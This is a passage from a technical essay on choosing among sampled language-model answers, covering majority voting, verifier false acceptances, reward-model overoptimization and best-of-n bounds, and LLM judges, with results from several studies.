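n* = 2 × ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

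In the example this gives 2.8, and the nearest odd number is three. Accuracy can also follow the opposite pattern, falling at first and rising later. This can happen if the easy problems have θ = 0.65 and the hard ones 0.1, because accuracy on the hard problems reaches its minimum quickly while accuracy on the easy ones is still improving. The theorem as printed swaps the conditions for the two patterns, but the paper's simulations agree with the version given here.

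The same work tested GPT-3.5 on four sets of multiple-choice questions, including AVERITEC, in which the model classified 500 claims by whether the evidence supported them. As the number of votes grew from 2 to 1,000, accuracy first rose and then fell. Accuracy on the easy questions rose throughout, while accuracy on the hard ones fell throughout. On one hard question, the model gave the correct answer 34 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 56 per cent of the time. At those rates, about fifty votes are enough for the wrong answer to win 95 per cent of the time.

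Chen and colleagues could predict the curve from a small number of votes by fitting a formula to each problem's behaviour. Their method needs problems with known answers, because repeated sampling shows which answer is most common but not whether it is right. It can help an operator choose a pool size for a type of task, but it cannot predict which new problems the vote will get wrong.

### The ceiling in measurements

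Bay and Yearick analysed logs from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the MATH-500 problems. A single attempt was right about 27 per cent of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45 per cent by about 64 candidates and changed it little after that, while coverage rose to 88 per cent with the full pool of 256. At that point, identification was therefore about 0.51, and voting had achieved about 30 per cent of the gain available from perfect selection.

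Bay and Yearick measure the variety of a model's answers by an effective number of answers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. If a model gives k answers with equal probability, this number is k. The median over the 500 problems was about 13, much lower than the 256 attempts. Bay and Yearick suggest that a vote settles after roughly as many candidates as the effective number, but this rule can fail badly when the top two answers are almost equally likely. Two answers with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 have an effective number of about two, yet it takes thousands of votes to tell reliably which is more common.

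On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100 per cent coverage, to the nearest point, with 10,000 candidates per problem. Majority voting levelled off at 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 77 per cent for a single attempt. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 93 per cent with one attempt to 97 per cent with voting. These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the gap between coverage and voting accuracy may differ for newer models.

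Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) made similar measurements in *Best-of-∞* for eleven newer open-weight reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They collected at least 80 answers per problem from each model and used them to estimate the accuracy of a majority vote over unlimited answers. The table shows the results for four of the models on AIME 2025 (30 competition problems), GPQA Diamond (198 multiple-choice science questions) and MATH-500.

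| Model | AIME 2025: one attempt / vote | GPQA Diamond: one attempt / vote | MATH-500: one attempt / vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.744 / 0.900 | 0.642 / 0.722 | 0.928 / 0.960 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.643 / 0.833 | 0.658 / 0.727 | 0.878 / 0.944 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 0.627 / 0.767 | 0.661 / 0.692 | 0.945 / 0.962 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.858 / 0.900 | 0.720 / 0.732 | 0.954 / 0.960 |

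The unlimited vote beat a single attempt in all 35 combinations of model and test that the paper reports. The gains were largest on AIME 2025, where answers are whole numbers below 1,000 and wrong answers can be spread across many values. They were smaller on GPQA Diamond, where each question has only three wrong options.

On individual AIME problems, majority voting sometimes selected a correct answer that most attempts missed, and sometimes rejected a correct answer the model had produced. Phi-4-reasoning, with 160 attempts per problem, produced at least one correct answer on 29 of the 30 problems, but its most common answer was right on only 25. On five of those 25, the correct answer won with less than half the votes, in one case with 30 per cent. On another problem, the correct answer had 28 per cent and lost to a wrong answer, 60671. GPT-OSS-20B also produced at least one correct answer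 on 29 problems, and its most common answer was right on 27. On one of those 27, the correct answer won with only 20 per cent of the votes.

Voting did little damage here because Phi-4-reasoning was rarely right on the four problems where its correct answer was outvoted. Compared with a single attempt, an unlimited vote solves an expected 0.35 fewer problems among those four and 6.1 more among the 25 where the correct answer wins. Discarding impossible answers before counting might have avoided some of the damage, because the winning answers on two of the four problems were 60671 and 487/3, which the competition's rules exclude.

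Small models without this kind of reasoning can do much worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt on most GPQA Diamond questions for two small models, one of which barely beat random guessing. An attempt to repeat the test with reasoning models ran into technical limits. The results in the table suggest that voting helps reasoning models on average, although it still hurts on some questions. GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer is wrong on 28 per cent of GPQA Diamond questions, and a large vote removes whatever chance a single attempt had of getting them right.

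Voting may do little for stronger models because their answers rarely vary. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) drew five answers per question on 1,037 questions from the admission test for American law schools. Leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89 to 95 per cent of the questions, and when they were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer every time. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 answers and made no correct answers wrong. Small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35 to 45 per cent of the questions, and voting raised their scores by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points. For one of them, a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, voting corrected 98 answers but made 58 correct answers wrong.

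### When the correct answer is rare

Methods similar to voting can handle answers that are close but not identical. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleDiag*, tested one on finding a button or other element on a screen. A model receives a screenshot and an instruction and returns the coordinates of a point to click, which is correct if it falls inside the target. The team sampled eight points per item and selected the medoid, the point with the smallest total distance to the others. Like a vote, this favours the largest group of similar answers.

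Across four models and five benchmarks, sampling eight points raised coverage by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points over a single attempt at temperature zero, but selecting their medoid changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points. When the samples included a correct position that the single attempt missed, it often appeared only once or twice among the eight, so the medoid usually fell in the larger cluster of wrong positions.

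The choice of baseline probably contributes to this result. When a model writes only a pair of coordinates, its answer at temperature zero is often close to its most common answer, so voting mostly returns the same position. If the model reasons at length before answering, its most probable chain of reasoning need not lead to its most common final answer, so voting has more room to improve on a single attempt.

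### When models share a misconception

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) argue that voting is unreliable for questions without an external check. They asked five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions and drew 25 answers per question at each of two temperatures. The questions covered reading comprehension (BoolQ), common sense (Com2Sense), expert knowledge (a subset of Humanity's Last Exam) and forecasts of events after the models' training.

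At temperature 1, voting changed a model's accuracy by −0.1 to +5.9 points on BoolQ, −3.1 to +1.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, and −3.9 to +1.2 on the forecasts. Accuracy on the forecasts stayed close to 50 per cent with or without a vote. On Humanity's Last Exam, single answers were right only 10 to 28 per cent of the time, far below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, so the models favoured the wrong answer. Pooling all five models' answers did not consistently help either.

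The tests are small, with 35 expert questions and 100 questions in each of the other sets. The margins of error are about ten points or more, so the study could not reliably detect a gain of a few points. However, its results make large, general gains on such questions unlikely.

Voting alone probably does not explain why the results for Com2Sense look so much worse. GPT-OSS-20B was right in 62.5 per cent of single answers but only 38.9 per cent of votes. For both figures to hold, its single answers must have been right at least 39 per cent of the time, on average, on the questions where its vote was wrong. With margins that close, repeating the vote should change the winner on roughly 13 of its 100 questions. Yet the winner differed between the two temperatures in only six of the 400 combinations of question and model. A difference in how the paper scored single answers and votes would be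 a simpler explanation.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried rules meant to overcome a mistaken majority, such as weighting answers by the model's stated confidence. Under another, the "surprisingly popular" rule, each respondent also predicts how others will vote, and the answer that gets more votes than predicted wins. Suppose 80 per cent of people wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but respondents predict on average that 92 per cent will. "No" wins because it gets 20 per cent of the votes against a predicted 8 per cent. The rule needs a minority that knows the truth and expects others to get it wrong. The language models rarely showed this pattern, and none of the rules improved accuracy consistently.

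Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so errors cannot scatter. In this respect they are the least favourable setting for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favourable. Their paper also attributes the success of repeated sampling in mathematics to verifiers that filter out wrong answers, which is true only of systems that use verifiers. Komiyama and colleagues measured gains from counting answers alone. A better explanation is that the most common answer to a mathematics problem is usually right. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' data, it was wrong on only 4 to 26 per cent of MATH problems, depending on the model. On those problems, a single wrong answer made up 65 to 87 per cent of errors, so the correct answer had little chance of winning.

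### Why voting remains hard to beat

When the most common answer is usually right, voting has the advantage of needing no reward model or judge, and counting answers takes almost no computation once the system has drawn the candidates. *The hybrid confirmation tree* cites earlier research on human groups, which found that simple majority voting does well in many settings and that more elaborate weighting schemes rarely beat it consistently.

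Komiyama and colleagues compared voting with other selectors on the same pools of five answers. On AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-20B, random picking was right 76.3 per cent of the time, and perfect selection would have been right 91.0 per cent of the time. Voting reached 85.4 per cent, about 62 per cent of the possible gain over random picking. The better of two methods that used the model as a judge reached 82.9 per cent, and three reward models reached about 80 per cent. Voting came first in five of eight such comparisons across three models. In the other three, the best alternative led by less than one point, which was within the margin of error.

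A method that overrules the majority vote must be accurate, because it can replace correct answers with wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls a change from wrong to correct a rescue and a change from correct to wrong a regression. Suppose the vote is right on 90 problems out of 100. A checker that wrongly overturns 5 per cent of those correct answers causes 4.5 regressions. To break even, it must rescue 45 per cent of the ten problems that the vote got wrong, and it can rescue a problem only if at least one of the candidate answers is correct.

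Other models can sometimes supply information that a vote lacks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared several methods of selecting from the same twelve candidates, all generated by one strong model. Selecting by the consensus of other models beat a vote among the candidates on every benchmark that still left room for improvement. A vote uses only how often one model gives each answer, whereas a different model may detect an error that the first model makes repeatedly.

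## What happens when tests or reward models pick the best of n?

Unlike a majority vote, a test suite or reward model checks the content of each answer, so it can pick a correct candidate that appears only once in the pool. How much extra candidates help depends on which mistakes the checker makes. If a pass-or-fail test accepts some wrong answers, accuracy levels off, possibly far below coverage. If a reward model gives its highest scores to a few wrong answers, accuracy can fall towards zero as the pool grows.

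### Why more attempts do not fix a faulty test

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability θ on each attempt. A test accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts a share f of the wrong ones, called the false-acceptance rate. Each attempt then yields an accepted correct answer with probability θ and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − θ)f. The share of correct answers among the accepted ones is

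θ / (θ + (1 − θ)f).

This formula does not depend on n, the number of candidates, and it holds whether the system returns the first accepted candidate or a random accepted one. More attempts make the test more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. The table shows this for f = 0.05.

| Success rate θ | Candidates | Chance of any acceptance | Coverage | Identification | Accuracy |
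|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Accuracy levels off at 69 per cent when θ = 0.10 and at 17 per cent when θ = 0.01. When θ = 0.01, going from 100 to 1,000 candidates raises coverage from 63 per cent to almost 100 per cent, but identification falls by the same factor, so accuracy stays the same.

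Equivalently, passing the test multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 1/f, which is 20 here. At θ = 0.01, the odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, so an accepted answer is still much more likely to be wrong than right. For 90 per cent of accepted answers to be correct, the test could let through only about one in 900 wrong answers. At θ = 0.10, one in 81 would be enough.

Rejecting correct answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If the test never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting correct ones only makes the system draw more candidates. If the test accepts some wrong answers, rejecting correct ones also lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct. At θ = 0.10 and f = 0.05, rejecting half of the correct answers lowers that share from 69 to 53 per cent.

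The rate f depends on the model as well as the test. If a model often forgets to handle empty lists and no test includes one, f on that problem can be close to 1. Adding different tests can lower f a great deal, though rerunning the same ones has no effect. A second test that independently catches 95 per cent of the remaining wrong answers lowers f from 0.05 to 0.0025. At θ = 0.01, that raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 17 to 80 per cent.

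### Programs that pass weak tests and fail stricter ones

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured false acceptances on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with a limited number of human-written unit tests per task. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests for the same tasks. The original tests acted as the verifier, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed the added ones. They used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

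Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests but fail the added ones. Across several model families, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose roughly linearly with the model's single-attempt accuracy. For some weaker models, this share was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Such a model cannot match one attempt by GPT-4o through resampling, however many programs it generates, because the share does not improve with n.

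The formula predicts part of this pattern even if f is the same for every model, because a lower θ gives a lower share of correct answers. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

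In one task, a model had to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Its program also converted every number to an integer, so it would turn 2.5 into 2. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers. Other faulty programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

The extended tests are also imperfect. Some tasks don't specify how to handle unusual inputs, so a reasonable program can fail. The team removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the added ones, since the added tests were probably at fault. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones should solve most of these short tasks at the first attempt, but the ceiling still applies to any model on problems it rarely solves.

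### How many attempts are worth making

With a pass-or-fail test, extra attempts never lower expected accuracy. They can still make a system less useful if returning a wrong answer is worse than returning nothing. For example, a programmer may prefer getting no program to getting one with a hidden bug.

Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a score of 1, a failure to find any passing program a score of 0, and an accepted wrong program a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They then computed the average score on HumanEval for every limit up to 200 attempts, without deducting anything for computation. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to attempt the tasks at all.

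Later attempts are riskier, even though each is independent of those before it, because the language model makes a second attempt only if the test rejected the first, which happens mostly on hard problems. The paper illustrates this effect with a simple model based on Llama-3.1-8B's results, in which 58 per cent of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.87, and 42 per cent are hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The test accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following probabilities for each attempt, provided that the test rejected all earlier ones.

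| Attempt | Task is hard | Test accepts a correct program | Test accepts a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Second | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Third | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is worth making a second attempt but not a third. If it does twice as much harm, only the first attempt is worthwhile. If it does no harm, it is worth continuing indefinitely. Accuracy then rises from 0.56 towards 0.72, and the system returns a wrong program on the remaining 28 per cent of tasks.

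The best limit on attempts varies widely between models and applications. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, wrong acceptances increased only gradually, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the cost was low. The experiment also used human-written tests, whereas in practice a system often has to use model-written tests, which may reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

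Stroebl and colleagues warned that weak verifiers could also harm training, because developers often train models on solutions that passed a check. A later experiment on grade-school mathematics supports this concern. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) trained a model on its own solutions over several rounds. Extra checks on the arithmetic and the intermediate values rejected 34 per cent of the solutions whose final answer was correct.

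Training on the solutions that passed these checks raised accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems from 45.5 to 51.2 per cent. When the only check was the final answer, accuracy levelled off at around 47 per cent, and with no check it fell to 41.4 per cent. Filtering out solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning therefore seems to help.

### Why the highest score can be misleading

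A reward model gives each candidate a score instead of a pass or a fail. Some scores are too high and others too low, and picking the maximum favours those that are too high. If ten candidates are equally good, the winner is the one with the most inflated score. If they differ in quality, the winner is usually both better than average and overrated.

This kind of error does not always make a larger pool worse. Suppose that quality and scoring error are independent and follow the same normal distribution. The best of 100 scores is then about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above average, but half of that is error. The winner's true quality is about 1.8 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.5 for perfect selection. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's true quality rises to about 2.3, although its score exaggerates the improvement.

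Accuracy can fall as n grows when the reward model makes its largest errors on a few bad candidates. In an invented example, 20 per cent of a model's answers are correct and score 0.9, 79 per cent are ordinary wrong answers that score 0, and 1 per cent are deceptive wrong answers that score 1. Best-of-n succeeds only if the pool contains a correct candidate and no deceptive one, which has probability 0.99^n − 0.79^n.

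| Candidates | Coverage | Accuracy of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 14 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Accuracy peaks at 14 candidates and then falls towards zero, because a large pool almost always contains a deceptive candidate. Yet this reward model would look excellent in an ordinary test that compares a random correct answer with a random wrong one, because it scores the correct one higher almost 99 per cent of the time.

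Such a collapse happens when deceptive answers rank above correct ones. A pass-or-fail test doesn't rank the answers it accepts, so if it accepted both the correct and the deceptive answers here, 95 per cent of accepted answers would be correct for any n.

### The decline in experiments

Cobbe and colleagues already saw a decline in 2021 when they used a 6-billion-parameter scorer to select solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Results improved as the number of candidates grew to 400, then got worse. They suggested that a larger search eventually turns up wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly. With 100 candidates per problem, however, selection let a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperform a single attempt by a 175-billion-parameter model.

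Taking a vote among the highest-scoring candidates could improve the results further. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 candidates, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. A single overrated solution is less likely to win a vote, because several high-scoring solutions have to reach the same answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings of many thousands of answers would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for human judgement. It labelled which answer in each pair was better, and they trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on these labels. They then used a proxy to select the best of n answers and scored the selected answer with the gold model.

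As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the amount of selection by the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the original policy. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of this quantity, the average gain in gold score closely followed

gain = d(α − βd),

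where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000 candidates.

The decline is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Under the formula, if the gain peaks at 100 candidates, about three-quarters of it remains at 10,000, and it disappears only at about 5 million. An operator who draws somewhat too many candidates wastes computation but loses little quality. Quality falls much faster in my invented example because the deceptive answers are always wrong and always picked over the others.

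Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Using a larger model to write the answers barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. Gao and colleagues also show that independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain why the gold score falls after its peak, because with such errors it would keep rising with the proxy's score. Some errors must therefore be unusually large or related to the quality of the answer.

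The 2022 results did not give a clear rule for how much training data a proxy needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a proxy learns from M comparisons and selection may use a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

They derive the rule from a simplified model in which answer qualities are independent and normally distributed. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the others. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected quality of the best of 2M answers, which grows only as the square root of log M. Once K exceeds about log M, stronger selection mainly exploits errors in the proxy.

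The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that extra training data brings slow improvement, since even squaring the number of comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only about 41 per cent. As in the earlier work, a large reward model was used in place of people, so both studies measure how well one model predicts another's preferences.

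### Limiting the influence of the score

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how errors in a reward model limit best-of-n. They use "coverage" in a different sense from the probability that a pool contains a correct candidate. Their coverage coefficient compares the model's policy π with a better policy π* that the system would like to match:

C = the average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers y drawn from π*.

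If π* is the original policy π restricted to its correct answers, then π*(y) = π(y)/θ for each correct answer y, and the coefficient C is 1/θ. A success rate θ of 0.2 gives a coefficient of 5. The coefficient does not depend on n, and a larger value means that good answers are harder to find.

They measure the reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over answers from the policy. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough n, they show that best-of-n falls short of π* by at most about

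C × log(1/ε)/n + √(nε²),

up to constant factors. The first term shrinks as n grows, because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n can make any particular answer up to n times as likely as it was under the policy. An average squared error of ε² over the policy's answers can therefore become as much as nε² over the selected ones.

In the invented example, ε² is 0.012, and most of it comes from the 1 per cent of answers that are deceptive. The second term reaches 1 at about 83 candidates, at which point the bound allows the selected answer to be wrong every time. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows at this rate, so a better proof cannot remove the problem.

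For tasks where each answer is either right or wrong, a sharper version of the bound replaces the first term with exp(−nθ), which is close to the miss rate (1 − θ)^n. Best-of-n then comes close to the best guarantee any method can offer, if n suits the problem. But the right n depends on θ and ε, which differ between problems and are usually unknown.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, separates the number of candidates from the strength of selection. It gives each answer a weight of

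w(y) = max(0, (score(y) − λ)/β).

The operator chooses β, and the algorithm uses the scores of n candidates to find the λ that makes the average weight equal to 1. It then accepts each candidate in turn with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Because scores have a maximum, the algorithm can multiply an answer's probability under the policy by at most a fixed factor, however large n is.

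With β = 0.19 in the invented example, λ is 0 and the weights are proportional to the scores. Correct answers contribute 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 to the total weight and deceptive ones contribute 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so the method returns a correct answer about 95 per cent of the time, after about five draws on average. It raises the probability of a deceptive answer from 1 to 5 per cent, whereas best-of-100 raises it to 63 per cent.

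The method still needs tuning. A large β makes it behave much like a single attempt, and a very small one makes it as greedy as best-of-n. In the example, it returns only deceptive answers if β is 0.001 or less. But the guarantee for a given β does not get worse as n grows, so an operator can choose β once and draw as many candidates as the budget allows.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single attempt, with best-of-n using 8,192 candidates.

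| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-n | GSM8K: pessimism | MATH: best-of-n | MATH: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The margins of error are about one point on GSM8K and four on MATH, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The clear exception is GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than a single attempt and pessimism prevented the drop. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses the best β for each test but a fixed, very large n for best-of-n. Pessimism looks most useful as protection against a poor reward model.

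### Scoring only the frequent answers

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines a vote with a reward model. It groups the candidates by final answer, discards every answer whose share of the pool is below a threshold α, and returns the remaining answer with the highest average score. Cobbe and colleagues had used the opposite order, scoring the candidates first and then voting.

The threshold works because a reward model that is accurate on average cannot make a very large scoring error on a common answer. An answer with probability α or more contributes at least α times its squared error to ε², so its error is at most ε/√α. With ε² = 0.012 and α = 0.05, this bound is 0.49. In the invented example, the correct answer scores 0.9, and no wrong answer that survives the filter can score above 0.49. If all the correct candidates share one final answer, that answer has probability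 0.20, well above the threshold, so accuracy approaches 1 as n grows instead of falling to 0.

Di and colleagues prove that the method's loss stays bounded as n increases, while voting and best-of-n can both fail on large pools. Their theory also covers systems that may submit several answers and succeed if one is right.

In tests on AIME24 competition problems, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters generated between 100 and 2,000 candidates per problem. The accuracy of best-of-n tended to fall as the number of candidates grew, and the accuracy of majority voting stayed low throughout. Best-of-Majority stayed fairly steady and beat both from 200 candidates onwards, but it only matched best-of-n with a smaller model on grade-school problems.

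The filter gives up some coverage to make identification easier. In most of the AIME24 tests, α was 0.005, so an answer had to appear at least ten times among 2,000 candidates. The filter discards a correct answer that appears only once or twice, although finding such answers is one of the main reasons to draw a large pool. A wrong answer that is common and overrated can still be selected. The theoretical threshold depends on the probability of the correct answer, which an operator usually doesn't know. Like voting, the method needs answers that a program can group.

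### When checking is exact

If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0), every answer it accepts is correct, even at a success rate of one in a million. If it also recognises the correct candidates, accuracy equals coverage. Large pools are most useful in this case, because one correct answer among thousands of failures is enough.

Formal mathematics comes closest to having a perfect verifier. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. Stroebl and colleagues therefore treat proof checkers as an exception to the limits they found for unit tests. A checker may run out of time on a valid proof, but the system can draw another candidate.

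OpenAI's large release of AI-written mathematics shows why identifying correct answers matters. The model worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reported that the papers contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, which is about 9 per cent of those attempted. Someone had to separate these results from the failures, and OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error.

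About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, as the Xena Project noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). That is roughly 325 papers, and readers of the other 400 or so have to rely on ordinary review, which can miss an error as small as a wrong sign. A proof checker rejects a step that depends on such an error.

The checker certifies only the formal statement, so that statement must match the original question. For example, n² − 3n + 1 > 0 is false for n = 1, where the left side is −1. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 1 − 3 gives 0 and the left side becomes 1. Someone who writes the claim in Lean with natural numbers can prove it for every n, even though the intended claim is false.

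If the model writes a new formal statement with each proof, the formula for faulty tests applies again. Suppose it proves the intended theorem in one attempt in 1,000 and a misstated version in another one in 1,000. The checker accepts both, so half of the accepted results don't answer the question, however many attempts the model makes. The solution is to settle on one formal statement before sampling and have an expert carefully compare it with the question. One comparison is then enough for any number of proofs, because they all use the same statement.

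## How well can a language model pick the right candidate?

A language model can judge candidates when there is no test suite or trained reward model, because it needs only a prompt. Its success varies widely. In experiments from 2026, model judges achieved about 80 per cent of the gain from perfect selection on two sets of mathematics problems, and between a quarter and three-quarters of it on software repairs. Seven judges combined achieved about 5 per cent of the gain on very hard exam questions.

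### Ways of choosing

A judge can score each candidate separately, compare candidates two at a time, or read the whole pool and name the best. A system can also skip the judge and return the candidate given the highest stated confidence by the model that wrote it, or it can have a model write a new answer based on the pool.

| Method | Extra calls, 8 candidates | Extra calls, 100 candidates | What gets worse in a large pool |
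|---|---|---|---|
| Score each candidate | 8 | 100 | Ties for the top score |
| Compare every pair | 28 | 4,950 | The number of comparisons |
| Read the whole list | 1 | 1 | The length of the prompt |
| Use stated confidence | 0 | 0 | The risk of a confident wrong answer |
| Write a new answer | 1 | 1 | The length of the prompt, and errors to copy |

A knockout tournament among n candidates needs only n − 1 comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the only correct candidate. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a model choose among eight software patches, it picked a correct patch on 74.6 per cent of tasks with a knockout and on 75.8 per cent when it compared every pair.

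In *Universal Self-Consistency* (2023), Chen, Aksitov and colleagues put all the candidates into one prompt and ask the model which agrees best with the rest. This extends voting to answers that a program can't group, but long candidates soon fill the prompt. A hundred patches of 8,000 characters each come to roughly 200,000 tokens. The order of the candidates can also affect the model's choice. A system can compare two candidates in both orders, but eight candidates have 40,320 possible orders.

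*LLM-Blender*, by Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), combines two of the methods. One model ranks the candidates by comparing them in pairs, and another writes a new answer from only the top-ranked ones, which keeps the prompt short.

A larger pool of candidates is likely to contain a more convincing wrong answer, whatever method the language model uses to choose, just as it is likely to contain one that a reward model overrates.

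### Why single scores tie

Sunkaraneni and colleagues compared scoring solutions one at a time with comparing them in pairs on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school math problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, wrote eight solutions to each of 1,319 problems, and the newer Qwen3-1.7B judged them. They averaged over subsets of the eight solutions to get results for smaller pools. Results are percentages.

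| Candidates | Majority voting | Single scores | Pairwise comparison | Coverage | Pools with a tie for top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.1 | – | 49.1 | 49.1 | – |
| 2 | 49.6 | 57.0 | 60.2 | 63.6 | 56 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 61.2 | 69.7 | 75.0 | 80 |
| 8 | 66.9 | 62.8 | 75.5 | 83.6 | 93 |

Pairwise comparison recovered 77 to 80 per cent of the oracle gap at every pool size. Single scoring recovered 54 per cent, falling to 40 per cent as the pool grew, and at eight candidates it did worse than a plain vote. The judge approved 96 per cent of the correct solutions but also 35 per cent of the wrong ones, so a larger pool usually contained several approved solutions that the scores could not rank. Single scoring then behaves like a faulty pass-or-fail test, and its accuracy levels off in the same way.

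Even with pairwise comparison, identification fell from 0.95 to 0.90 as the pool grew from two candidates to eight. Accuracy still rose because coverage grew faster than identification fell.

Part of the gain over voting may come from the judge, Qwen3-1.7B, working out the answers itself. It used about 60 times as many tokens to judge the solutions as Qwen2.5-1.5B used to write them. A fairer test of selection would also measure how often Qwen3-1.7B solves these problems on its own with the same number of tokens.

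A stricter prompt can make single scores more informative. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B judged research proposals one at a time. With the standard prompt, it accepted every sound proposal but rejected only 5.4 per cent of the weak ones. With the stricter prompt, it rejected 55.6 per cent of the weak ones but accepted only 74.4 per cent of the sound ones.

Acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that a proposal was sound by 1/0.946, or 1.06, with the standard prompt and by 0.744/0.444, or 1.7, with the aggressive one. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B accepted 94 per cent of correct software patches and 96 per cent of incorrect ones, so its approval was no evidence that a patch was correct.

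### Choosing between software patches

Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran their main experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with hidden tests. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, attempted each issue eight times and then chose among the resulting patches.

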